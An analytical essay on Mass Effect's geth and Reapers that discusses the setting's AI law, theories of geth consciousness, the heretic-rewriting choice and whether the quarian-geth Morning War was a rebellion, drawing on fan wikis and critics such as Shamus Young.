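# The geth, the Reapers and the conflict between makers and machines in Mass Effect

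## The trilogy, its species and its machines

Mass Effect is a series of science fiction video games by the Canadian studio BioWare. The first three, released in 2007, 2010 and 2012, tell one story set in the late 22nd century. A human officer, Commander Shepard, tries to stop the Reapers, ancient machines that wipe out every advanced civilization in the galaxy about every 50,000 years. The story also involves a conflict between a species named the quarians and the geth, networked machines that the quarians built as a workforce. Some 300 years before the first game, the quarians tried to destroy the geth and lost their home world in the attempt.

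Casey Hudson directed all three games. He pitched the project to BioWare's founders in 2003, hoping to give the studio its own science fiction world on the scale of *Star Wars*. Drew Karpyshyn was lead writer on the first game, which introduces the Reapers. He shared the role with Mac Walters on the second, and Walters led the writing of the third, in which the Reapers explain their actions.

Microsoft published the first game for the Xbox 360 in November 2007. Electronic Arts, which bought BioWare's parent company around that time, published the second in January 2010 and the third in March 2012. Two of the downloadable additions that followed matter a good deal to the machines' story: the free Extended Cut, which lengthened the third game's endings, and *Leviathan*, which explains where the Reapers came from. A remastered collection of the trilogy came out in 2021. A fourth game, *Andromeda*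 (2017), moved to another galaxy and a new cast. EA is closing BioWare and has cancelled the fifth game, according to Gamereactor's *EA shuts down BioWare and cancels the next Mass Effect* (2026).

The geth have a large role in the trilogy because BioWare changed its plans twice. In early drafts the enemy was an alien species, the batarians, but the developers replaced them with the geth to sharpen the conflict between humans and machines. BioWare then planned to reduce the geth to a minor role after the first game, but kept them prominent because players liked them.

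### Choices that carry over

Each game alternates gunfights with long conversations, in which the player picks Shepard's replies from a wheel of options. Many replies only draw out information, but others decide who lives or which side Shepard backs, and the games score some of these as Paragon (roughly, conciliatory) or Renegade (ruthless). Loading the saved file from one game into the next carries these decisions over, so the trilogy's story is a set of possible histories.

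At the end of the first game, Shepard can send the fleet to rescue the galaxy's ruling Council or hold it back and let the Council die, and the next two games carry on from that choice. According to *ME2 Codex*, a fan transcription of the second game's built-in encyclopedia, humanity lost eight cruisers and their 2,400 crew saving the Council in 2183, but this is true only if Shepard sent the fleet. The role of Legion, the geth who speaks for its people, also depends on the player. Legion first appears in the second game, aboard a derelict Reaper, where it shoots some of Shepard's attackers before others disable it. Shepard's team carries the inactive body back to the ship, and Shepard can then switch it on and recruit it, leave it switched off, or hand it over to researchers. If Shepard never switched it on, a stand-in with no history with Shepard takes its place in the third game.

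The quarians and the geth make peace in only some playthroughs, so any statement that they do needs a condition attached. Players also choose some branches more often than others. John Ebenger, who designed cinematic scenes for the games, said in 2020 that only about 8% of players took the Renegade route. The player's choices can't change the fact that the quarians built the geth or that the Reapers come, and every Shepard who reaches the end hears the same argument from the machine that directs the Reapers.

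The games' encyclopedia, called the codex, is more reliable on what people in the setting believe about machines than on the machines themselves, because BioWare's writers composed it from the standpoint of the galaxy's organic species, whose knowledge is patchy. In the *ME2 Codex*, the Reapers are a myth about monsters that eat stars. *ME3 Codex*, a transcription of the third game's version, still credits the Protheans, an extinct people, with the galaxy's great works of engineering in its entry on them, although Shepard learned in the first game that the Reapers had built those works. The main entry on the geth is word for word the same in both transcriptions.

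### Shepard, the Citadel and the peoples of the galaxy

**Shepard** is a special forces soldier in the navy of the Systems Alliance, the body that represents humanity in space. The player chooses Shepard's sex, appearance and temperament. In the first game, the Council makes Shepard a Spectre, one of a small corps of agents who answer only to the Council and may act outside the law.

**The mass relays** are enormous structures that send ships across the galaxy instantly. The largest can send a ship thousands of light years, but only to one fixed relay, while smaller ones reach a few hundred light years in any direction. Ordinary faster-than-light engines are slow by comparison, so civilizations settle in dense clusters around the relays and have explored less than 1% of the stars.

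**The Citadel** is a space station nearly 45 kilometres long, home to some 13 million people and the seat of galactic politics. Its Council was founded by the asari, who are long-lived and act as mediators, and the salarians, who gather intelligence. The turians, who supply most of the warships, joined later. Humanity can win a seat at the end of the first game. The Council has no formal power over other species' governments, but any species that wants an embassy on the station must accept the Council's accords.

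The 17 million **quarians** live on the Migrant Fleet, a flotilla of about 50,000 vessels. They have weak immune systems and wear sealed suits. Other species look down on them, partly because they made the geth and partly because the fleet strips resources from the systems it passes through.

**The geth** are software. Hundreds of programs may run together in one body, or "platform", and they reason better when more of them are linked. After driving out the quarians, they withdrew behind a dark nebula called the Perseus Veil, and for centuries no ship with an organic crew returned from there.

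**The Reapers** are sentient starships that wait in the space beyond the galaxy between harvests. They leave the relays and the Citadel in place so that each new set of species develops along paths the Reapers chose. They can also gradually take control of the mind of anyone exposed to them, a process the games call indoctrination.

### AI, VI and the Council's law

People in the setting divide thinking machines into two classes, which the law treats differently. An artificial intelligence (AI) is a self-aware computing system that can learn and decide for itself. Building one requires adaptive code, a slow and expensive education, and a specialized quantum computer called a "blue box". According to the *ME2 Codex*, an AI cannot travel over a network. Without its box it is only files, and loading those files into a second box produces a different personality because the hardware varies in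 small, unpredictable ways.

A virtual intelligence, or VI, is interface software that imitates conversation. It may have a face and a manner and seem sentient, but it has no awareness and cannot learn or act independently. VIs run home computers, screen calls and search archives, and any software shop sells them. The quarians once used VIs to preserve the personalities of their dead. They knew these VIs were not aware, and began research into true AI partly in the hope of making them aware.

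The geth fit neither definition very well. They began as robots with VI software, and their makers intended them to have only trainable reasoning at the level of an animal. A strict VI cannot learn, but the geth could, and they became aware when their learning programs started to share work over networks. The rule about blue boxes does not hold for them either, since geth programs move from body to body all the time. In this setting, a machine that nobody classed as an AI can therefore become aware, and a law that depends on the classes would not cover it. The *ME2 Codex* compares the first geth to modern security mechs, the simple armed robots that guards use. After geth forces killed thousands of soldiers and security staff on the Citadel in 2183, companies filled the empty posts with those same mechs. Unlike the first geth, the mechs run a very limited VI and have fixed, narrow duties.

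AIs, by contrast, are "technically illegal" in the space the Council governs, and one division of the Citadel's police is responsible for finding them. By 2183, though, the Council had licensed four corporations to develop AI for research, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the fan-run Mass Effect Wiki. Governments broke the rules. *Mass Effect: Revelation*, Karpyshyn's 2007 prequel novel, centers on a secret Alliance laboratory at Sidon, whose discovery in 2165 brought humanity heavy fines and a censure. Seven years later Eliza, an AI sponsored by the Alliance, became sapient on a station beyond Pluto.

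Accounts differ on how the policy began. The codex says the geth victory led to the "legal, systematic repression" of AIs across galactic society. The Mass Effect Wiki says the Citadel species were already worried about AI before the geth woke, and took the geth as confirmation. A scene in *Citadel*, a 2013 addition to the third game, helps clarify this. In an archive recording from 1896, the year the quarians went into exile, three armed police officers confront three unarmed mechs that house the last AIs on the station. One of the mechs protests that their appeal has not been heard. An officer answers that the Council will never reverse its own edict, and the officers shoot all three.

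If those AIs could appeal, they presumably had some legal standing until shortly before the purge. Most likely, unease about AIs was long-standing, and the quarians' defeat turned it into a purge. The AIs on the Citadel had taken no part in the war. The Council killed them for what the geth had done after the quarians tried to kill the geth.

Advocacy groups in the setting oppose the policy, arguing that an AI is a living, conscious being with the same claim to rights as anyone else. They consider the word "artificial" a slur and prefer "synthetic", which is why the games use the terms "organics" and "synthetics".

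### The machines in each game

*Mass Effect* opens in 2183 with a geth attack on a human colony. The geth are following Saren Arterius, a turian Spectre who has gone rogue, and the Council sends Shepard after him. Saren's flagship, Sovereign, turns out to be a Reaper that stayed behind to let the others in and has been manipulating Saren's mind to that end. Sovereign and a geth fleet attack the Citadel, which is secretly the relay through which the Reapers plan to arrive, and the defenders destroy Sovereign. For nearly the whole game, the geth are simply enemies to fight. Two characters offer theories of the conflict between organics and synthetics, and although each blames the other side, neither expects peace. Tali, a quarian engineer in Shepard's crew, explains that synthetics need nothing organics have to offer, and so have no reason to trade or talk with them. A rogue AI hiding on the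 Citadel tells Shepard that organics must always "destroy or control" synthetic life.

Shepard dies in the opening minutes of *Mass Effect 2*, and Cerberus, a human-supremacist organization, spends two years reconstructing the commander. The new enemy is the Collectors, insect-like servants of the Reapers who abduct whole human colonies and feed the people into a Reaper under construction. Shepard's ship now carries an AI, EDI. Legion, a geth, explains that most geth refused Saren, stayed at home and attacked nobody. Those who followed him, whom Legion calls heretics, left geth society with the consent of the rest and formed the armies of the first game. The codex estimates that they may be only 5% of the geth. Shepard has to decide what happens to the heretics and later destroys the unfinished Reaper, but the rest of the Reapers are already on their way.

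In *Mass Effect 3*, the Reapers arrive and overrun Earth. While Shepard looks for allies, the quarians go to war to retake their home world, Rannoch, and the geth accept help from the Reapers to survive. The war ends with the quarians dead, the geth dead, or both living on Rannoch, depending on what Shepard has done in this game and the last. Shepard then reaches the Crucible, a device that many lost civilizations helped design, and meets the Catalyst, the AI that made the Reapers. It maintains that created minds always rebel against their creators, and that synthetics would one day exterminate organic life without the harvest. The player can destroy the Reapers, take control of them, merge organic and synthetic life or, since the Extended Cut, refuse to choose.

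Over the three games, machines go from being enemies to being people with their own side of the dispute, but at the end the Catalyst, the most powerful of them, says that conflict between machines and their makers can never stop. Some players hear this only hours after watching the quarians and geth begin to live together on Rannoch. Either the Catalyst knows something about created minds that a few weeks of peace cannot disprove, or it is wrong and has been killing civilizations over a mistake. The trilogy contains evidence for both, and whether it presents machine uprisings as inevitable or avoidable depends on how strong that evidence is.

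## How the geth think and what it means to change a geth mind

The trilogy describes the geth in more detail than any other created minds, so they are its best test of the Catalyst's claim. Geth thought happens among many small programs, none of which can do much alone. This makes it hard to say what counts as one geth, or what a geth loses when somebody changes its opinions.

### Programs, platforms and consensus

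According to the fan-written guide Fextralife, the geth began as VI software that was as advanced as the quarians could make it without making it sentient. A single program has enough processing power to move a body and interpret sensor data, but little more than instinct beyond that.

The quarians also designed the programs to run more efficiently in a network. Linked programs share the routine work of moving and sensing, which frees capacity for harder problems. A group of geth can therefore analyse a situation and plan tactics, which no program in the group could do alone. Sharing work in this way is also how the network could become aware although no single program in it was. According to Fextralife's page on the first game, closeness matters as well as numbers, and each geth seems cleverer as more of them gather nearby.

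Bodies matter much less to the geth. In the codex's example, a geth that was a two-legged soldier an hour ago is now a four-legged heavy weapon and may be a starship an hour from now. Most of the time the programs run in server hubs without a body. In the second game, Shepard visits a geth station that is over 15 kilometres long. It has no air and hardly any gravity, because geth need neither. One hall is full of huge computers that hold the residents' collective memories.

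Linked programs pool their memories and processing power, and they decide what to do by consensus, exchanging data until they agree. Before a geth platform acts, its own programs must agree.

Legion, the geth whom players get to know best, is unusual. It runs 1,183 programs, while other platforms hold roughly a hundred according to the Mass Effect Wiki, or hundreds according to the codex. The geth sent Legion out alone after Sovereign's destruction to retrace Shepard's travels, and it needed that many programs to reason and speak with no other geth around. Sylvia Feketekuty, who wrote the character for the third game with Trick Weekes, has described Legion as an anonymous collective that went off on its own. It can reconnect to the rest of the geth when it likes, and otherwise works in a sort of offline mode.

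When Shepard asks the geth for its name, it answers "Geth". EDI, the ship's AI, then quotes the man in Mark's gospel whose demons call themselves Legion, "for we are many". The geth, which refers to itself as "we", accepts this as an appropriate metaphor.

Legion patched a hole in its body with a piece of Shepard's old armour. According to TV Tropes, when Shepard asks why it used that piece, Legion says "there was a hole" and, when pressed, "no data available". The Mass Effect Wiki takes this as a sign of an irrational, perhaps sentimental act, which would contradict the idea that geth only calculate. It might also mean that the motive belonged to the group and that no program in it had a recorded reason. BioWare's artists first added the armour to the design just for fun, so the writers may not have had an answer either.

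In the third game, a substitute replaces Legion if Legion is dead or was never activated. It also runs 1,183 programs, according to the Mass Effect Wiki, but it has no data on anything after the geth attack that opens the first game. It is colder towards Shepard, thinks worse of organics, and cannot work out why Legion cooperated with a human. Since the two have the same number of programs and much the same purpose, the difference in attitude seems to come from what Legion lived through.

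### A hive, an android and a VI

In Jordan Erica Webber and Daniel Griliopoulos's 2017 book *Ten Things Video Games Can Teach Us*, Weekes says the writers wanted to avoid the usual artificial intelligence of fiction, which is "all but a human brain that happens to be in a robot". They were drawn to an intelligence that forms by consensus and grows as more geth join. Chris L'Etoile did much of this work. According to the games site Giant Bomb, he wrote the background of the geth and the character of Legion before he left BioWare after the second game.

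The real hive mind in Mass Effect is the rachni, an insect-like species with a queen. People often call the geth a hive mind too, but according to the fan-made lore page Fables.gg, geth can't share what they see and hear as the rachni do, and greater numbers only increase their capacity to think. Geth do share memories, so the difference is probably that rachni see through each other's eyes as events happen, while geth read each other's records afterwards. The geth also have no queen or other program that gives the rest orders, and a platform cut off from the others can still reason if it carries enough programs.

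EDI is closer to the familiar android. She is a single mind with a sense of humour, and she runs every system on the ship herself. Legion admires her for this and wonders how she stays stable. In *Mass Effect Retrospective 21* (2015), the critic Shamus Young suggests that Legion is popular partly because it is a rare fictional robot without "Pinocchio Syndrome", the wish to become a real boy.

A geth program running alone would be roughly a VI. The games never give the number of programs needed for awareness, and there may be no sharp threshold. The third game makes this more confusing by calling Legion's substitute the "Geth VI", even though it has as many programs as Legion and firm opinions about organics.

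### Whether the geth are conscious

Webber and Griliopoulos read the geth through functionalism, a theory that the American philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. It defines a mental state by what the state does. Pain, for example, is the state that damage tends to cause and that makes a creature flinch and avoid the same thing next time. Neurons do this job in people, and the theory allows software to do it in a geth.

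The geth suit functionalism well, since they keep their minds when they change bodies. But the theory says only that the geth have minds like ours if they have the right internal organization. Shepard can watch Legion remember, hesitate and change course without knowing whether the organization behind that behaviour is the right one. Other philosophers doubt that organization is enough. In 1978, Ned Block imagined the people of China signalling to one another by radio to copy the workings of one brain, and he doubted that the whole system would feel anything. A geth platform is almost the same arrangement, with programs in place of people.

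In a 1967 paper later known as *The Nature of Mental States*, Putnam wrote that a creature that feels pain cannot consist of parts that would each qualify as feeling pain on their own. He added this condition to keep a swarm of bees from counting as a single creature in pain. The geth meet it in the second game, because a lone program has no more than instinct, but they have trouble meeting it in the third.

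Erin Archer asks whether the geth have souls in a chapter of *Technology and Theology* (2021) that draws on Thomas Aquinas and Origen of Alexandria. For Aquinas, the soul is the form of a living body, which makes that particular body alive. This account fits the geth badly, since they are not living bodies in his sense and treat the bodies they use as vehicles. Origen's account, from the third century, is more promising. He taught that God made all rational beings equal and alike, before they had their present bodies, and that they became different through their own free choices.

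Archer also argues that the geth's split over Saren shows they have free will. Without it, either all of them would have followed him or all would have refused. The second game's codex entry on the heretics, which Gamicus' *Geth* reproduces, similarly concludes from the split that individual geth must have more free will, and perhaps more personality, than anyone had thought.

This conclusion is premature, because a split proves only that the geth differ from one another, and things can differ without being free. Two thermostats with different settings, for example, can respond differently to the same temperature. Young asks why geth would ever disagree, since they run on the same hardware, start with the same priorities and spend most of their time in server racks, without the varied experience that makes people differ. He suggests that disagreement under those conditions looks like a software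 bug, whereas Origen would have seen freedom in it. The example of Legion's substitute partly answers Young's question, because it shows that experience can make geth differ, but it doesn't show whether their choices are free.

Thomas Faller's essay *We Are Legion* (2019) compares the awakening of the geth with Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". The comparison fits the early geth, who began to ask about their own existence and whether they had souls. But Descartes's argument can prove a mind's existence only to the one doing the thinking. He had to infer that other people had minds, as Shepard must with Legion. The argument also depends on an "I", while the geth of the second game call themselves "we".

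None of these readings settles whether the geth are conscious, and the games can't settle it either, because they only show geth from outside or through geth recordings. In *A Matter of Life and Geth* (2011), Young grants that a machine isn't alive, but holds that anything intelligent enough deserves at least some of the rights of a person, whatever it is made of. By this standard, Shepard can judge whether Legion deserves rights by talking to it, without knowing whether it is conscious. The drawback is that the standard might give rights to something with no inner life. The quarians may have made the opposite mistake, denying rights to beings that had an inner life, when they tried to destroy the geth.

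Young also questions how alien the geth are. He argues that an intelligent being need not care whether it lives or dies, and that "I think, therefore I am" need not lead to "I want to be". Yet the geth fight to survive as soon as they are aware, as an animal would. Their long-term plan is stranger. They are building an enormous structure in space to hold every geth program at once, so that no geth would again have to think with only part of its mind.

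### The heretics and their virus

The heretics left the other geth because the Reapers offered them a body that could hold all geth, in return for their help. The majority wanted nearly the same future but insisted on building it themselves.

In the second game, Legion tells Shepard that the heretics have a Reaper virus that would make all other geth agree with them. Asked how it works, Legion answers that an equation with the result 1.33382 would return 1.33381. Every higher process builds on such results, so the change would spread upwards until the geth reached different conclusions. The Mass Effect Wiki takes the line as a reference to a famous fault in Intel's Pentium processor, which got some divisions slightly wrong. Many players remember this rounding error as the reason the heretics follow the Reapers, but the heretics were already following them before the virus appeared. In the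 argument that prompted Young's essay, one of his readers claimed, citing Legion, that the heretics follow the Reapers only because of a computer glitch.

Some viewers disliked the idea. The post for *Spoiler Warning S4E47*, an episode of a commentary series on Young's site, called it a missed opportunity, and one reader agreed that a floating-point error makes the geth sound stupid. Another pointed out that the heretics don't have the error and sincerely believe in the Reapers' plan. This reading is better because "heretic" means someone who believes the wrong thing, and the geth let the heretics go in peace, which suggests they didn't see them as malfunctioning.

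The virus is frightening because it changes so little. It would leave a geth's memory and reasoning intact and alter one value at a level far below its arguments. The geth would then reason its way to the new belief and find no error. Young quotes a thought experiment from *Extra Credits*, a web series about game design, that applies this to people. In it, someone removes your deepest belief without your knowledge, so completely that you and your former self could hardly stand each other.

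Legion asks Shepard to help destroy the virus and the station where the heretics keep it. Once aboard, Legion reports that it could instead use the virus on the heretics, who would then rejoin the majority.

### The vote inside Legion

Shepard can ask several times during the mission which option Legion prefers, but Legion never has an answer. Looking through a window at the heretics' stored memories, it wonders how the two groups became so different and asks, "What did we do wrong?" It eventually reports that 573 of its programs favour rewriting the heretics and 571 favour destroying them.

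Those figures add up to 1,144, 39 short of the 1,183 programs that Legion carries. The Mass Effect Wiki suggests that the other 39 may be low-level programs that take no part in such decisions, or that they may be undecided or abstaining. Either way, rewriting leads by two votes but has the support of fewer than half of Legion's programs.

Legion doesn't treat a majority of two as a decision, because the geth need a consensus and this is far short of one. It gives the choice to Shepard, on the ground that Shepard has fought the heretics. Legion's substitute in the third game can't understand why any geth would let an organic choose the fate of other geth. Its confusion is reasonable, since Legion knows far more than Shepard about what rewriting would do to a geth, and the heretics have no say.

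If Shepard chooses to rewrite the heretics, the station sends out a pulse that alters them. If Shepard chooses to destroy them, Legion releases the antimatter in the station's core. The game treats rewriting as Paragon and destroying as Renegade, though many players thought these should be reversed.

### Mercy, brainwashing or repair

Rewriting the heretics can be defended as mercy because their minds will not survive the mission unchanged either way. One commenter under Young's *Spoiler Warning S4E48* (2011) argued that rewriting at least gives them a second chance. They would bring their memories back to the other geth, who could study how the heretics had gone wrong. Another commenter said that brainwashing sounded better than execution.

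How merciful it is to rewrite the heretics depends on what makes a geth the same geth over time. If memory does, the heretics survive with changed opinions, but if judgement does, then rewriting the judgement that led them to leave the majority ends them and gives their memories to someone else. Legion's substitute thinks differently from Legion because it remembers less, which suggests that memory and judgement are hard to separate.

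Young thought rewriting worse than killing, mainly because of what it would do to the geth who used it. War is so destructive that even bitter enemies sometimes avoid it. Rewriting demands almost nothing of the side that uses it, so the geth would have little reason not to use it in their next serious dispute. The side that was losing the argument would have the strongest motive to use it, and bad ideas would replace good ones. In time the geth would lose the ability to reason together, which is the only way they reason. By Young's count, destroying the station kills some thousands of geth, but the habit of rewriting could ruin all of them.

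Young's readers objected that the heretics had already built the virus, and destroying one station doesn't erase the knowledge that such a virus is possible. Other geth could invent it again, or develop a defence against it. One reader answered that the virus needs a storage device that only the Reapers could supply, which would make it hard to repeat. By 2015 Young was less certain, and allowed that the damage may have come when the heretics first chose force over debate, whatever Shepard did afterwards. His argument is still the best one against rewriting, but it is about precedent, and it would lose most of its force if the geth could use the virus only once.

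Other players thought it was a mistake to talk of brainwashing at all. One described the geth as a single entity in billions of pieces, some of them broken, and saw a choice between mending the broken pieces and throwing them away. On this view, Legion is proposing maintenance, since only people can be brainwashed.

Another commenter asked how anyone knew which pieces were broken, since Legion's being on Shepard's side doesn't make it the sane one. That objection is hard to answer. A repair needs a standard of correct working, and the only one available is the majority's opinion of the Reapers. The heretics could have described their own virus as a repair in the same terms. Geth beliefs are easy to edit because geth are software, but that is no reason to think the editing is harmless. Legion's own programs, which should be well placed to judge, split almost evenly over it.

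In *Don't Fear the Reapers, Fear Multiculturalism* (*Game Studies*, 2019), David Callahan reads the scene in light of the history of colonialism. He notes that the terms "heretics" and "our truth" recall real disputes over religion and culture, and that players can spend many minutes hearing arguments about one group's power over another's fate. In the third game, Shepard decides the fate of all the geth. Callahan writes that altering a species' destiny or ending it echoes what the Reapers do and also what settlers did, and still do, to Indigenous peoples.

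The comparison partly applies to the heretics. Canada, where BioWare made the games, took Indigenous children from their families for over a century and put them in residential schools meant to strip them of their languages and beliefs. Officials defended this as kindness, much as players defend rewriting the heretics. But the heretics had attacked human colonies and the Citadel, and were preparing to use the virus to draw all other geth into their war on organic life, so Shepard has a claim to self-defence that settlers did not. That claim justifies stopping the heretics, but it doesn't obviously justify making them agree.

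The choice has modest consequences in the third game, which rates each ally's forces in points. The geth fleet is worth 450 if Shepard rewrote the heretics and 150 if Shepard destroyed them. The quarians' ratings change by the same total in the opposite direction, so a player who wins both as allies gets the same sum either way. Destroying the heretics also makes peace between the two peoples somewhat easier, although the second game had marked it as the ruthless option.

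### What Reaper code changes

In the third game, the quarians destroy the structure that the geth were building, which already held many geth programs. The survivors have fewer minds to think with, so they become less intelligent. To avoid extinction, they let the Reapers control them in exchange for an upgrade. These same geth had earlier turned down Sovereign's offer of a Reaper body because they wanted to make their own future.

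Legion tells Shepard that Reaper code makes geth thought more like organic thought and makes true consciousness possible. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the geth find this beautiful and would die for it. Legion keeps some of the code and later tries to give it to all geth, free of the Reapers' commands. Copying the code is not enough, so Legion has to spread its own personality through the network, which kills it. In its last moments it says "I" instead of "we", as does the large geth that speaks to Shepard afterwards.

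The code benefits a single program by giving it a whole mind of its own, whereas it used to need neighbours to think. An enemy could no longer make the geth stupid by destroying their servers.

But the geth also lose some of what made them distinctive. They used to reach decisions by pooling what they knew, and individuals with separate interests may find that harder. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the upgraded geth care more about their own survival and are more willing to strike back at the quarians who are shooting at them. The writing also moves the geth closer to the kind of robot Weekes had hoped to avoid. The second game treated Legion as a person even though it was made up of many programs, while the third treats it as fully alive only once it has become an individual, as a human is. L'Etoile had left by then, which may have contributed to the change.

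The upload also resembles the heretics' virus more closely than the game acknowledges. Both come from the Reapers, and both would change how every geth thinks. The two do differ, because the virus forces a conclusion while the code adds an ability that the geth seem to want. But Legion could not decide for the heretics when its programs split 573 to 571, and it uploads the code on behalf of the whole species without any vote that the player sees.

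Legion's use of "I" is also puzzling. If the code makes every program an individual, a platform with 1,183 of them has more reason than before to say "we". Under Putnam's condition about swarms, too, the whole no longer counts as a mind once each part has its own. The scene presents Legion as a machine that has finally become someone, but given the game's account of the code, 1,183 separate minds could equally be replacing Legion's single one.

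## The Morning War between the quarians and the geth

"The Morning War" is the geth's name for the war in which they drove out their makers, according to Giant Bomb, while quarians tend to call it a rebellion. Whether the two peoples could have avoided it matters a good deal to the trilogy's larger question of whether makers and machines must come into conflict, because its causes are better documented than those of any other such conflict in the games.

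### From servants to enemies

The quarians built the geth in the late 1850s, by Earth's calendar, as labourers and tools of war. According to Mass Effect Wiki's *Quarians*, they limited the geth to the level of a VI with the Council's laws against AI in mind. This safeguard applied to each geth separately. The quarians wanted the geth to do more complicated work, so they kept modifying them and developed the network that linked them.

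That network eventually made the geth conscious. The codex text on the Mass Effect Wiki calls the result a "bottom up" mind, because nobody planned it. Builders of an ordinary AI work from the top down, designing its hardware and software to be conscious from the start. According to the same entry, this difference makes it misleading to cite the geth as an example of the extreme risk of AI development. That is fair to AI researchers, but it also means that the quarians never decided to create a mind or considered how they would treat one.

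Then a geth began asking its overseer about the nature of its existence, including whether it had a soul. The quarian government panicked and ordered all geth terminated immediately, hoping to prevent a revolution. The geth had worked for the quarians for nearly forty years by then, if the dates on the wiki and in the Citadel's archive are both right.

Many quarians opposed the order. The government declared martial law and forced them to surrender or destroy their geth servants. The authorities detained or killed an unknown number of geth sympathizers.

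The quarians broadcast a signal to shut the geth down, but the geth refused the command. In Giant Bomb's version, this made the quarians panic and start shooting, and the geth picked up weapons only after that. The fighting spread across the planet.

### The fighting and the escape

The quarians had badly underestimated the network. According to the codex, quarian records describe geth that did not flinch from gunfire, and the geth lost thousands of bodies in assaults on quarian positions. They shared files as they fought, so when a body was destroyed they lost hardware but no memories. They could sacrifice bodies because they could build more, whereas the government's order would have ended the programs themselves. The codex's conclusion that geth have no concept of self-preservation therefore confuses a geth with its body.

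Billions of quarians died in the war. The 17 million now living on the Migrant Fleet equal less than 1% of that number, even if only two billion died. The geth also destroyed the databanks in which the quarians kept the personalities of their ancestors.

The quarian survivors escaped only because the geth stopped chasing them. According to the Mass Effect Wiki, the geth no longer saw the ships as a threat once they had fled a certain distance. The geth could have wiped out their makers but did not, which is hard to reconcile with a hatred of organic life. The wiki's explanation, though, makes this sound more like an assessment of danger than an act of mercy. If the geth spared anyone who posed no threat, some of the quarians still on Rannoch should also have survived, especially those who had risked their lives for the geth, but no account mentions any survivors there.

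The Council refused to help the refugees. It soon closed their embassy to punish them for carelessness, and a treaty forbade attacks on the geth to avoid provoking them.

For the next three centuries, the geth stayed behind the Perseus Veil and kept developing. The heretic forces that fought Shepard included leaping machines that Alliance soldiers called hoppers, which resembled nothing in the quarians' records. BioWare's artists left old battle damage out of Rannoch to show that the geth had kept it almost pristine. Although the geth had a planet's resources, they never pursued the fleet of patched-up ships carrying the last of their enemies.

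This long restraint is the trilogy's best evidence that the geth wanted to be left alone. It is stronger evidence than anything Legion could say, because it lasted for centuries while no outsider was watching. Still, the crews that never came back from geth space suggest that the geth killed people who had only crossed a border. Their isolation also meant that until Legion appeared, outsiders could hear about the war only from the quarians, who had lost it.

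### Three tellings of the war

In the first game, according to the Mass Effect Wiki, the quarian engineer Tali explains that her people struck first to stop the geth before a war could start, and that they underestimated how far the geth had developed. Shepard can reply that the quarians had attempted genocide. Tali was born in 2161, more than 260 years after the exile, so she knows only what other quarians have taught her. Her version leaves out the quarians who defended the geth, because her people have forgotten them. The fleet's ceremonies are also selective. In the second game, an admiral opens a hearing by thanking the ancestors who saved the quarians from the geth by founding the Migrant Fleet, but not the geth for turning back.

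Shamus Young wrote that he had wanted to hear the geth side ever since Tali told hers. Legion tells it in the second game. If Shepard asks, Legion plays a recording from the geth's shared memory in which an early geth haltingly asks its master whether it has a soul. Tali had already mentioned this exchange, so the two accounts support each other, but Legion adds that other geth had asked the same question before. According to Mass Effect Wiki, Legion explains that this was only the first time the question frightened the quarians. Tali describes the quarians responding to a change in the geth, while Legion's account places the change in the quarians, since the geth were doing what they had done before.

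Legion's choice of recording also favours the geth, because it shows them before anyone had fired a shot and leaves out the billions of deaths that followed.

The fullest account of the war is in an optional mission in the third game, in which Shepard's mind enters the geth consensus to clear out Reaper code. Shepard finds video logs from before and during the war, which Legion or its substitute explains. The player has to unlock the logs, and Gamepressure's *Rannoch, Geth Fighter Squadrons* includes directions for seeing them all. Some show quarians who took the geth's side. A player who skips the mission can decide the fate of both peoples without learning that these quarians existed.

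Young, in *Mass Effect Retrospective 43* (2016), concluded from the logs that the quarians were "brutal, callous, merciless, and wrong". He wrote that the geth held back until the quarians had pushed them to the brink, and stopped as soon as the quarians retreated. He prefaced this with "if these memories are to be believed", but noted that nothing else in the games contradicts them.

His caution is reasonable because the logs come from the geth's own archive. Legion also has much to gain from Shepard's sympathy at this point, and it isn't being candid. While Shepard works, it secretly rescues geth who have renounced the Reapers, later explaining that it feared Shepard's allies would object. TV Tropes reports that fans have grown more critical of Legion over the years. Some call its history of the war heavily biased because it passes over how close the geth came to killing every quarian.

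The geth seem more likely to have chosen which records to show Shepard than to have forged them. Geth pool their memories, so the archive should also hold what the geth who killed those billions of quarians recorded of their deaths, which is the part of the war Shepard hears least about.

The accounts agree that the quarians attacked first, which is the most important fact. Tali concedes this against her own people's interest, and it also appears in the codex, despite the codex's organic point of view. The existence of quarian dissenters is less certain, since only the geth remember them. There is better evidence that the geth stopped pursuing the quarians, because the Migrant Fleet survived and no geth came after it for 300 years.

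### Whether it was a rebellion

The geth refused an order from their makers, but that makes them rebels only in the weak sense that a prisoner who resists execution is a rebel. The war would be a revolt in the usual sense only if the geth had planned or tried to overthrow the quarians before the government moved against them. None of the three accounts includes such a plan, and even Tali describes the quarian strike as preventive.

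"Slave uprising" is closer, but it fits only if the geth were persons while they worked, had no choice about the work, and fought to be free of it. The network was probably aware before the order came, and a geth with an overseer could not quit. But no geth in any of the accounts asks for freedom, or even to stop working. The one that alarmed its overseer wanted an answer to a question, and it may well have gone back to work once it had one.

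The case that the geth acted in self-defence is very strong at the start of the war and much weaker by the end. The geth had not attacked anyone, and the government meant to destroy all of them. But self-defence must be proportionate to the danger, and billions of deaths are difficult to justify that way, especially since most of the dead can't have been soldiers. The games don't explain how they died. The geth may have killed nearly all of them directly, or many may have starved when a society that relied on geth labour fell apart. The geth would be guilty of very different things in each case.

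Martial law makes it doubtful that the quarian government sincerely believed the geth were only equipment. A government doesn't normally detain or kill citizens for objecting to the shutdown of faulty equipment, and one that fears a revolution already suspects that its machines have grievances. A quarian official might still have described the conflict as a failed shutdown of faulty machines. Giant Bomb's sequence fits that description well, since the first shots come from panic after the shutdown failed, but the description requires that the geth were only equipment, or at least that the government thought so.

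The war is best described as an attempted extermination that the geth resisted, at first in self-defence and later with a loss of life that self-defence may not excuse. "Rebellion" is a poor word mainly because it suggests that the geth attacked first, when the quarians did.

### The quarians' reasons for striking first

Young calls the quarians "genre-savvy". When they saw that their robots had become conscious, they recognized the beginning of a familiar story about a robot uprising, and they caused the uprising by trying to get rid of the robots first.

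The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. In his example, a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money, which makes the bank fail. The quarians' order likewise brought about a war with the geth, who had shown no sign of wanting one before they had to fight to survive.

Merton, however, could stipulate that the bank in his example was sound, while nobody can be as sure about the geth. The strike produced this conflict, but the geth might not have remained peaceful for another century even if the government had left them alone.

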